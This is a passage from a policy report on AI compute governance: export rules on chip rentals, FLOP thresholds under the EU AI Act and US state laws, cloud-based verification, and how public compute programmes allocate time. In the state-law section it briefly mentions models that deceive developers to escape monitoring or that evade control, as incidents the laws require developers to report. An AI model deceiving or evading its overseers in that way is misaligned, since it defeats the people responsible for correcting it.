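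The best argument for allowing rentals is that they leave the United States more control than the alternatives do. An American supplier can cut off a tenant overnight, and the tenant's payments support that supplier. If the tenant turns to smuggled or Chinese chips instead, Washington loses the leverage and information that rentals provide. Whether this argument is right depends mostly on how good those alternatives are. Restricting rentals will leave Chinese developers with less computing power if Chinese factories cannot make enough competitive chips, but otherwise it will mainly give those factories more customers.

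Nvidia has long argued that export controls help its Chinese rivals. It opposed the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as harmful to American competitiveness, and that May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, and the fall could mean either that Chinese chips had become good substitutes or that buyers had accepted worse ones because they had no choice.

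The shortage of 2026 weakened Nvidia's commercial argument. A company that can sell every chip it makes loses little when the government forbids some sales, at least until supply catches up. American developers may benefit if, as The Information reported, the new rule helped lower rents in November. Foreign data centres with Chinese tenants face more risk, because they have already paid for their chips and may have to replace a large customer by February.

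Other governments object more to Washington's power over their own supply than to its controls on China. The European Commission protested in January 2025 that EU countries should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The Diffusion Rule had put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the capped middle tier, although goods are supposed to move freely among them. The November rule removed the threat of caps for Europe but placed a licence requirement on five countries that have spent heavily to attract data centres.

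Those countries have a reason to cooperate, because BIS will consider their record when it decides on licences for their companies. It has also raised the possibility of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. A week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use. Malaysia could use those figures to argue for more licences, or BIS could use them to find data centres whose chips do not match their declared customers.

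## What duties come with using large amounts of compute?

A developer that is free to buy or rent chips under export law may still take on legal duties by using enough of them. Once a training run passes a set number of FLOP, the developer must do things such as test the model, publish safety plans or report accidents. These compute thresholds do not allocate compute or cap its use. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶.

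### Estimating the size of a training run

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it chooses in advance:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

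6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 63 per cent of the EU threshold. Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is almost four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, its main training run comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model far above the EU threshold.

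The amount of compute used can be checked independently from the number of chips and how long they ran. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $16 million, and reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ would cost about $163 million. SpaceX's block of 50,000 H200s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six days and 10²⁶ in about two months.

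California and New York count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward their thresholds. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its main training run would exceed both states' thresholds if it used another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or rights across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

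The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers can calculate their compute use in advance, so the two weeks may well start before training ends. In its notice, the developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. They must:

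- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the Commission
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

A developer that rents its chips needs the data centre's help to secure the hardware, so this duty is likely to become a security clause in its supply contract. Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice or by other means that satisfy the Commission.

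Smaller training runs can bring lighter duties. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the rules for general-purpose models took effect. The guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model capable of generating text, images or video is general-purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The startup that needed 120 GPUs for two months could have these duties, since its run would use about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

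Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. These powers apply to the European market and do not allow the Commission to take away a developer's chips in the United States.

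The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The amendments kept the 10²⁵ threshold and the four duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a separate category based on what a system does. The amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Such a provider deals mainly with one office in Brussels instead of authorities in 27 countries.

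### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, listed as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time it releases such a model, the developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

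The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Internal use matters because a developer may use its strongest model for months before the public can.

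New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with a revenue-based one. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

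The main duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follow California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and renew it at least every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This requirement is the closest of all these duties to a licence, but developers have to supply information and pay a share of the office's costs, not prove that their models are safe. Accredited New York universities doing academic research are exempt, as is Empire AI, a publicly backed computing consortium.

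| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
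| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

If Anthropic's revenue continued for a year at its third-quarter 2026 pace, a 3 per cent fine would be about $2 billion, while California's maximum fine for one violation would equal less than eight minutes of revenue. The state laws therefore rely more on publicity, and on the risk that a false statement will come to light, than on the size of the fines.

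According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and New York's penalty clause has the same limit. A well-funded startup with little revenue could spend $163 million on a training run and have to report incidents, but those clauses would not penalise it for failing to report them.

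Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Its SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue tests but is the first to require a yearly independent audit of large developers. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that most of the law's duties, including the audits, begin in 2028. In September California passed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of them. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, told CBS News that the industry could not simply "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

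These laws also apply to developers based outside the three states because they cover models available to users in those states. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and designed its safety framework to match all three laws.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws, but it had not passed a comprehensive federal law by early December 2026, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Neither an executive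 order nor the policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 can repeal a state law. None of the administration's main attempts to override state AI laws has been a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would also apply above 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states go further (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November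 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a law that overrides stricter state rules less likely.

### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

Developers do the counting under all these laws, and a regulator cannot easily tell whether they have counted honestly. The companies that supply their chips know more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they require banks to look for money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. Cloud companies would have four roles:

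- as securers, they would protect models and data centres from theft and attack
- as record keepers, they would note who used how much compute
- as verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their claims
- as enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules

The proposal depends on what a cloud company can learn without reading its customers' files. The company can often tell training from inference, and Heim and colleagues think it can probably also estimate the compute used from billing records and basic data on how hard the chips are working. It cannot tell from these records what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check these things, it would need access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest.

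Suppose a customer reports a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its cloud company billed it for 10 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold. At 25 per cent, they would have performed 9 × 10²⁴, just under it. Some of the hours may also have gone on experiments or on serving users. Billing records could therefore reveal a large lie, but would seldom show whether a training run near the threshold had crossed it.

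Google, Meta and SpaceX are harder to check because they train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company supplies to itself. A developer then couldn't escape the rules by owning its chips, but it would have to report on itself. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers may move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments adopt the scheme.

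President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. BIS proposed a rule to this effect in January 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have gone no further. An order Trump signed in January 2021, which also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, survived. The November 2026 export rule also includes customer checks, but they are meant to detect Chinese ownership rather than dangerous training runs.

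In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader scheme, SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to keep the ability to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. None of the four threshold laws that the EU and the states have adopted gives cloud companies a comparable role.

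### Do thresholds catch the right models?

A fixed threshold becomes easier to avoid as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP a little over two years later, and no state duty would apply. As chips get cheaper, more developers will also exceed the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

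Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, accept that efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold and say that any law using one needs a way to update it. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's aim. It should rise as the frontier moves if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, but fall if the aim is to watch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability is no less dangerous once several laboratories have it.

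A laboratory can also save compute by copying another developer's model. If it trains its own model on Claude's answers, for example, it benefits from Anthropic's training, but the FLOP Anthropic used would not normally count towards the laboratory's total.

Developers and users can also improve results after training, by spending more compute on each answer. The amount is roughly:

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

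The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If a user has it make 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, it uses 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much, while its training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly, though these figures are illustrative. The EU threshold and Biden's revoked order both ignored inference, and so do the state definitions of a frontier model.

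Thresholds do cover some inference, because once a model exceeds one, the duties extend to how people use it, and the state laws also cover its use inside the company. But a model can stay below the threshold and become dangerous only with heavy use. That use also requires chips from a supplier, so Ansari considers extending the cloud companies' role to inference. However, a training customer is usually a large company with a long contract, whereas inference involves many small automated requests from many accounts. Ansari found that 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none was adequate against a government that ran the model itself and wanted to evade control.

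Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, mainly makes large runs harder to detect. A developer that uses four clouds must still count the FLOP from all of them towards the legal total. But if each cloud supplies 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none will see a run above 10²⁶, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. A regulator would have to collect records from all four and recognise that the accounts belong to the same customer. Runs on very loosely connected networks have so far been small. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. By the formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

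The broadest objection is that compute is a poor measure of risk. Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposes much lighter duties. The researcher Sara Hooker goes further. According to Ansari's summary, she holds that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Biology is the clearest example, since AlphaFold 2 needed so little compute. Biden's order addressed this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No current state law has an equivalent.

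Pistillo and colleagues defend compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look from regulators, not as a precise measure of danger. Evaluations then assess whether those models are actually dangerous. A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance and an outsider can check it afterwards, but nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists. A high compute threshold also spares universities and small companies from having to prove that their models are harmless.

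This is a good answer when the filter catches too much, because a closer look can clear a harmless model, but a weaker one when it catches too little, because nobody looks at the models it misses. The EU's law allows for both mistakes, since a developer can contest its classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The state laws offer neither option. A developer that never trains a model with more than 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models are. If a developer has crossed the law's threshold with one model, AGORA's text of the law only encourages it to report accidents involving its smaller ones.

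## How do governments hand out the compute they pay for?

Most university researchers cannot afford even modest AI training runs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Governments try to fill the gap by paying for public compute and awarding it under their own rules. Users often pay nothing, so access depends more on expert review and less on price than it does in the commercial market.

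### From application to award

Most programmes follow similar steps, and ACCESS, which allocates time on supercomputers funded largely by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), publishes its rules in detail. It accepts US-based researchers in any field, from graduate students upwards, and companies that will publish their work. Since an NSF notice of July 2025, it has turned away people without an institution, such as retired or self-employed scientists. It also excludes users with ties to organisations on several government lists, including the Entity List that BIS uses for export controls.

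The more computing time an applicant wants from ACCESS, the longer the application. ACCESS hands out most of its time in credits, and its *Credit Exchange and Calculator* equates one credit with about one hour on one processor core. An hour on a GPU takes more credits. According to ACCESS's *Project Types*, the smallest projects can receive up to 400,000 credits for a short summary, the next size up to 1.5 million for a one-page proposal, and the size after that up to 3 million for a three-page proposal. Above that, ACCESS sets no general limit, but applicants must write a proposal of up to ten pages and wait for one of two rounds a year.

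For the two smaller sizes, staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the request suits the machines. Volunteer experts review requests for the two larger sizes, and may not judge those from their own institution or from recent collaborators. They assess the methods, the research plan and how efficiently the project would use the machine. If another funder has already reviewed the science, the reviewers do not review it again.

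The experts recommend awards without considering how much capacity is available. When their recommendations for the largest projects add up to far more than the machines can supply, a formula cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. Applicants can appeal against a reduced award within four weeks, but rejected applicants must submit a new request in the next round.

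For the three smaller award sizes, a researcher gets half the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report. The researcher then exchanges credits for hours on a particular machine, though its operator can decline the request. Unused hours expire when the project ends, and for the biggest users, a large unused balance can reduce the next award. A researcher who has hours still has to queue for the machine, often under fair-share scheduling, which the next section covers.

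Reviewers expect applicants to show how they calculated the hours they request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives good and bad examples. In one good request, the applicants plan 200 training runs and cite earlier work in which a run took about 500 hours on an Nvidia A100. They divide the resulting 100,000 GPU-hours between two machines. A weak request is for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s in each node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants support this only with past experiments that took 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours, and never explain how many they will run. The calculation can be hard to get right. Another sample, also marked excellent, lists a month of OpenAI tokens at $1,335, although its own figures add up to $1,375.

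### Who can get what

The table compares ACCESS with four other programmes. The details for Europe and India are from 2025.

| Programme | Who may apply | Who decides | Price | Size or length | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Researchers and teachers at eligible organisations in the US, including some companies | Expert reviewers, then a committee of suppliers | Free | Up to 12 months; start-up awards up to 3 months | An AI component; open results |
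| ACCESS | US-based researchers and teachers, including those at companies | Staff for small requests, experts for large ones | Free | Up to 3 million credits; no general limit for the largest projects | Published results; progress reports |
| INCITE | Researchers and organisations anywhere | Managers of the programme and its two computing centres, guided by expert rankings | Free, or full cost if the results are proprietary | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | A need for one of the largest machines; regular reports |
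| EuroHPC AI Factories | Companies and researchers in participating countries | EuroHPC, with outside experts for large requests | Free for research and for eligible small firms | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours by a fast route, more by a slower one | Companies publish their results |
| IndiaAI | Indian startups, small firms, universities, students and public bodies | IndiaAI, a government programme | Up to 40% off the rent | Case by case | The user pays the rest of the bill |

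The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and combines federally funded machines with chips, software and tokens from companies. It was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for coordination, a web portal and user support.

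At least two experts review each full NAIRR request. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches the successful projects to resources, and may give a project a different amount of compute or a different machine than it requested. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask that the companies among the suppliers not see their requests, which matters if they plan to expose flaws in a company's model.

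The government also influences research through the topics it favours. The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By January 2026, the priorities also included scientific discovery, automation and open-source tools (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*).

INCITE, run by the US Department of Energy, serves much larger projects. It awards time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory. A typical project should use about 20 per cent or more of a major part of the machine, such as its processors or memory, according to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. The proposal's narrative can run to 15 pages, and applicants must show by tests that their software works well across many processors. The request from the startup that needed 120 GPUs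 for two months would probably be too small. Its 173,000 chip-hours equal about 43,000 node-hours on Frontier, at four accelerators per node. INCITE may turn away requests below 20 per cent of an average award, a threshold of at least 100,000 node-hours.

EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers and shares the computing time with the host countries. Its AI Factories, launched in 2024, add technical help and are meant especially for startups and small firms. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that EuroHPC is free to researchers and open to companies that commit to publishing their results. Europe planned 15 AI Factories by 2026 and had selected 19 by October 2025. The startup's request would have exceeded the limit for the fast route, so outside experts would have reviewed it.

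IndiaAI mostly subsidises the rent that approved users pay for chips owned by private cloud companies, which it selects through tenders. In 2025 users paid an average of about ₹65 per GPU-hour, or roughly $0.75. At that rate the startup's run would have cost about $130,000, compared with $406,000 at the American price of March 2026, although the Indian average includes weaker chips than the H100.

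### A year on Frontier

INCITE allocates up to 60 per cent of the available time on Frontier and Aurora. Most of the rest goes to projects that serve the Energy Department's priorities and to requests that each centre's director approves. INCITE sets aside 10 per cent for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. The example below assumes that this is 10 per cent of INCITE's own share, that Frontier has 9,400 nodes, and that maintenance and faults take up 10 per cent of the year.

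| Share of Frontier's time | Calculation | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 9,400 nodes × 8,760 hours | 82.3 million |
| Available to users | 90% of the year | 74.1 million |
| INCITE | 60% of available time | 44.5 million |
| Early-career researchers | 10% of INCITE's share | 4.4 million |
| Other routes | 40% of available time | 29.6 million |

INCITE's share would cover 89 projects of 500,000 node-hours each, the lower end of its usual range, or 22 at the upper end. For 2026, INCITE gave Rommie Amaro, of the University of California, San Diego, 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier to study a protein on the surface of HIV. That is nearly 3 per cent of INCITE's share in the example, or the equivalent of 140 nodes running all year.

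### More applicants, the same number of awards

Competition for INCITE awards has increased. INCITE supported 75 of 108 proposals (69 per cent) for 2024, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. For 2026 it supported 75 of 143 (52 per cent) (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2026). Applicants requested 103.5 million node-hours for 2024 and 141 million for 2026.

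INCITE's announcement for 2026 doesn't give the total hours it awarded, but the Frontier example allows an estimate. On the same assumptions, Aurora's roughly 10,600 nodes would add 50 million node-hours, and a smaller Argonne machine called Polaris nearly 3 million. So applicants asked for about one and a half times what INCITE could give. For 2020, they had asked for more than three times what it planned to award, according to Berkeley Lab. The ratio has probably fallen because Frontier and Aurora are so much larger than the machines they replaced. The ratio also understates demand, since INCITE discourages small requests and expects special justification for anything above 2 million node-hours.

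Demand for NAIRR is harder to judge because the announcements of its new centre count awards, not applications. NSF puts the total at more than 800 research projects since 2024. Counting awards can also hide failures, such as resources that go unused. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI. Most were run by companies, but NAIRR was included. The study found that seven of the ten reported no measure of whether people used what they received.

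Lavinda also describes a stalled award. A company had given Lavinda's team 25 seats on an AI service, but university policy required a review even of free tools. Eighteen days after Lavinda asked for the review, the university had sent only an automatic receipt. This is a single case told by the person it affected, but a NAIRR award that includes a company's models could stall in the same way.

Researchers generally wait longer for larger allocations. ACCESS usually decides on small requests within two weeks, as does NAIRR on its start-up awards. A full NAIRR request can take three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts. INCITE's call for 2027 closed on 15 June 2026, with results planned for November and access from January. If INCITE keeps the same calendar, a researcher who had an idea in late June 2026 would have to apply in spring 2027 and could not start until January 2028.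 INCITE suggests that researchers who are waiting ask a centre's director for a small amount of computing time, which they can do all year.

### Public capacity beside a laboratory's

Nagar and Eaves calculated in August 2025 that NAIRR had the computing power of about 5,000 H100s. Anthropic has been renting a block of H200s from SpaceX that is ten times as large. NAIRR would need about 19 months to perform the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the American state laws apply, if it did no other work and ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

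Even those 5,000 are spread across several machines. Dahan and colleagues list federally funded systems with about 1,360 H100-class chips at five universities and supercomputing centres, alongside many older models. Some of these systems also serve ACCESS users.

Europe spends more but faces a similar gap. EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and Anthropic will soon be paying SpaceX more than that every three months. India reported more than 38,000 GPUs of various kinds by late 2025, several times NAIRR's capacity, but they belong to private companies that also have other customers.

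### What is public compute for?

The usual economic case for subsidizing compute starts with public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which nobody can stop others from using. Published research has both properties, though compute itself has neither. Nagar and Eaves argue that universities and non-profits need government help to buy compute because they capture little of the value of what they discover. This argument depends on the duty to publish, which gives the public something in return for the compute. Recipients of IndiaAI's discount generally don't have to publish, so the case for it rests more on building up Indian industry.

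Supporters also want researchers to depend less on a few companies. Allen and Taufer note that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI found none from academia. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, report hopes that public capacity will create competition in a concentrated market and let governments rely less on large foreign technology companies.

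Yet Sitaraman and Parek classify both NAIRR and IndiaAI as outsourced provision, in which governments obtain AI resources from private companies. This is quick because the companies already have the machines, but it can entrench those companies, make the government dependent on them and keep officials from learning how the technology works. Donated capacity can also become unavailable. NAIRR listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in both September 2025 and January 2026.

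The government can reduce this risk by owning machines and buying from several suppliers. Frontier uses AMD's chips and Aurora uses Intel's, so INCITE does not depend on Nvidia. A supplier also cannot take back a government-owned supercomputer at 90 days' notice. However, publicly owned machines depend on government budgets. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) pointed out that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded NAIRR. The NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027.

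Nagar and Eaves mainly complain that the American programmes are too small. Whether this matters depends on what the programmes are for. NAIRR has too little compute to train a rival to the leading models, but much useful research needs far less. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 5,000 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP, more than it took to train AlphaFold 2, in about 14 hours. NAIRR has supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or about 360 a year. If each project lasted a year and the chips were divided equally, each would have about 14 H100s, over three times as many GPUs as the typical academic in the survey. A university that wants to study how very large models behave during training would still have to work with a company.

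Adding chips will not help much if researchers leave them idle. On the National Research Platform, a shared network of more than 1,400 GPUs, average use rose from 21 to 31 per cent after the operators introduced reservations for A100s, according to *The National Research Platform* (2025). This increase from better rules was equivalent to putting about 140 more GPUs to work. Some of the platform's chips are old, and average use can be low even when researchers are queuing for the newest ones.

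Expert review is slow and takes up reviewers' time. In Britain, *FAIR-Compute* (2026) found that allocation reviews took 60 to 100 person-hours and concluded that manual review, not hardware, was the main administrative bottleneck. DiRAC, a British supercomputing service for physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications per round under what *FAIR-Compute* calls "double jeopardy", which usually means reviewing the same science once for funding and again for computer time. *FAIR-Compute* proposes a quick route for small or exploratory requests, which it expects to cost about £30,000 a year. ACCESS already works this way for small projects. It holds back half the credits until it receives a progress report, which limits how many are wasted if a project was a poor choice, so it can check less at the start.

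Expert review also tends to favour people who already have resources, a problem that quick routes do not solve. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71 per cent of users of the NSF's shared machines and three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. Those universities also do much of the country's research, so the figures do not prove that reviewers were biased. But NAIRR advises applicants to show experience at a similar scale, which is hard to gain without a large machine. Its start-up awards help by letting newcomers run tests first. ACCESS's preference for NSF-funded projects may also matter more now, since the share of proposals that the NSF funds fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year.

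Companies that could pay for compute sometimes get it free. INCITE's reviewers ask whether a project needs such a machine, but not whether the applicant could pay to use one. For 2026, INCITE gave Type One Energy, a fusion company, 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier, and Qubit Pharmaceuticals 1.3 million on Aurora. At four accelerators per node, Type One's award is 4.4 million accelerator-hours, worth $4.4 million even at $1 an hour. A company must pay the full cost if it wants to keep its results to itself. This is a reasonable bargain, but a company that publishes its results can still gain trained staff and practical knowledge that its competitors lack.

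India made a much larger award to a single company in 2025, when it gave Sarvam, a startup building a national language model, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, or 1.5 times what all of NAIRR's federally funded H100-class chips could supply in a year. At a market price of $2 an hour, the chips would have cost $36 million. Sarvam had announced $41 million of funding in 2023, so paying that price would have left it little money to run the company.

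## Can users and engineers set the rules themselves?

Researchers who receive computing time from a government or university usually have to share the machine with others, and on some clusters they help to write the rules for doing so. Elinor Ostrom, the political economist whose ideas Garrido-Merchán applies to AI, studied when such arrangements last. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each one gets the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Ostrom answered that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone. Many real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems belong to a limited group that makes its own rules, and some have lasted for centuries. In 1990 she set out eight principles that the lasting ones tend to follow:

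1. The members know what they share and who may use it.
2. The rules on use suit local conditions and match what members must contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor use are members or answer to the members.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities accept the members' right to organise.
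8. In a large system, small self-governing groups sit inside larger ones.

Compute resembles Ostrom's cases because nobody else can use an hour that one user spends on a chip. But it is easier to keep people out of a cluster than a fishery, because the cluster's operator can close their accounts. Heavy use makes the queue longer, but it doesn't destroy the cluster the way overfishing can destroy a fish stock. Nobody can save an idle hour for later, so a good rule has to keep the chips busy as well as divide them fairly.

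### How fair-share scheduling works

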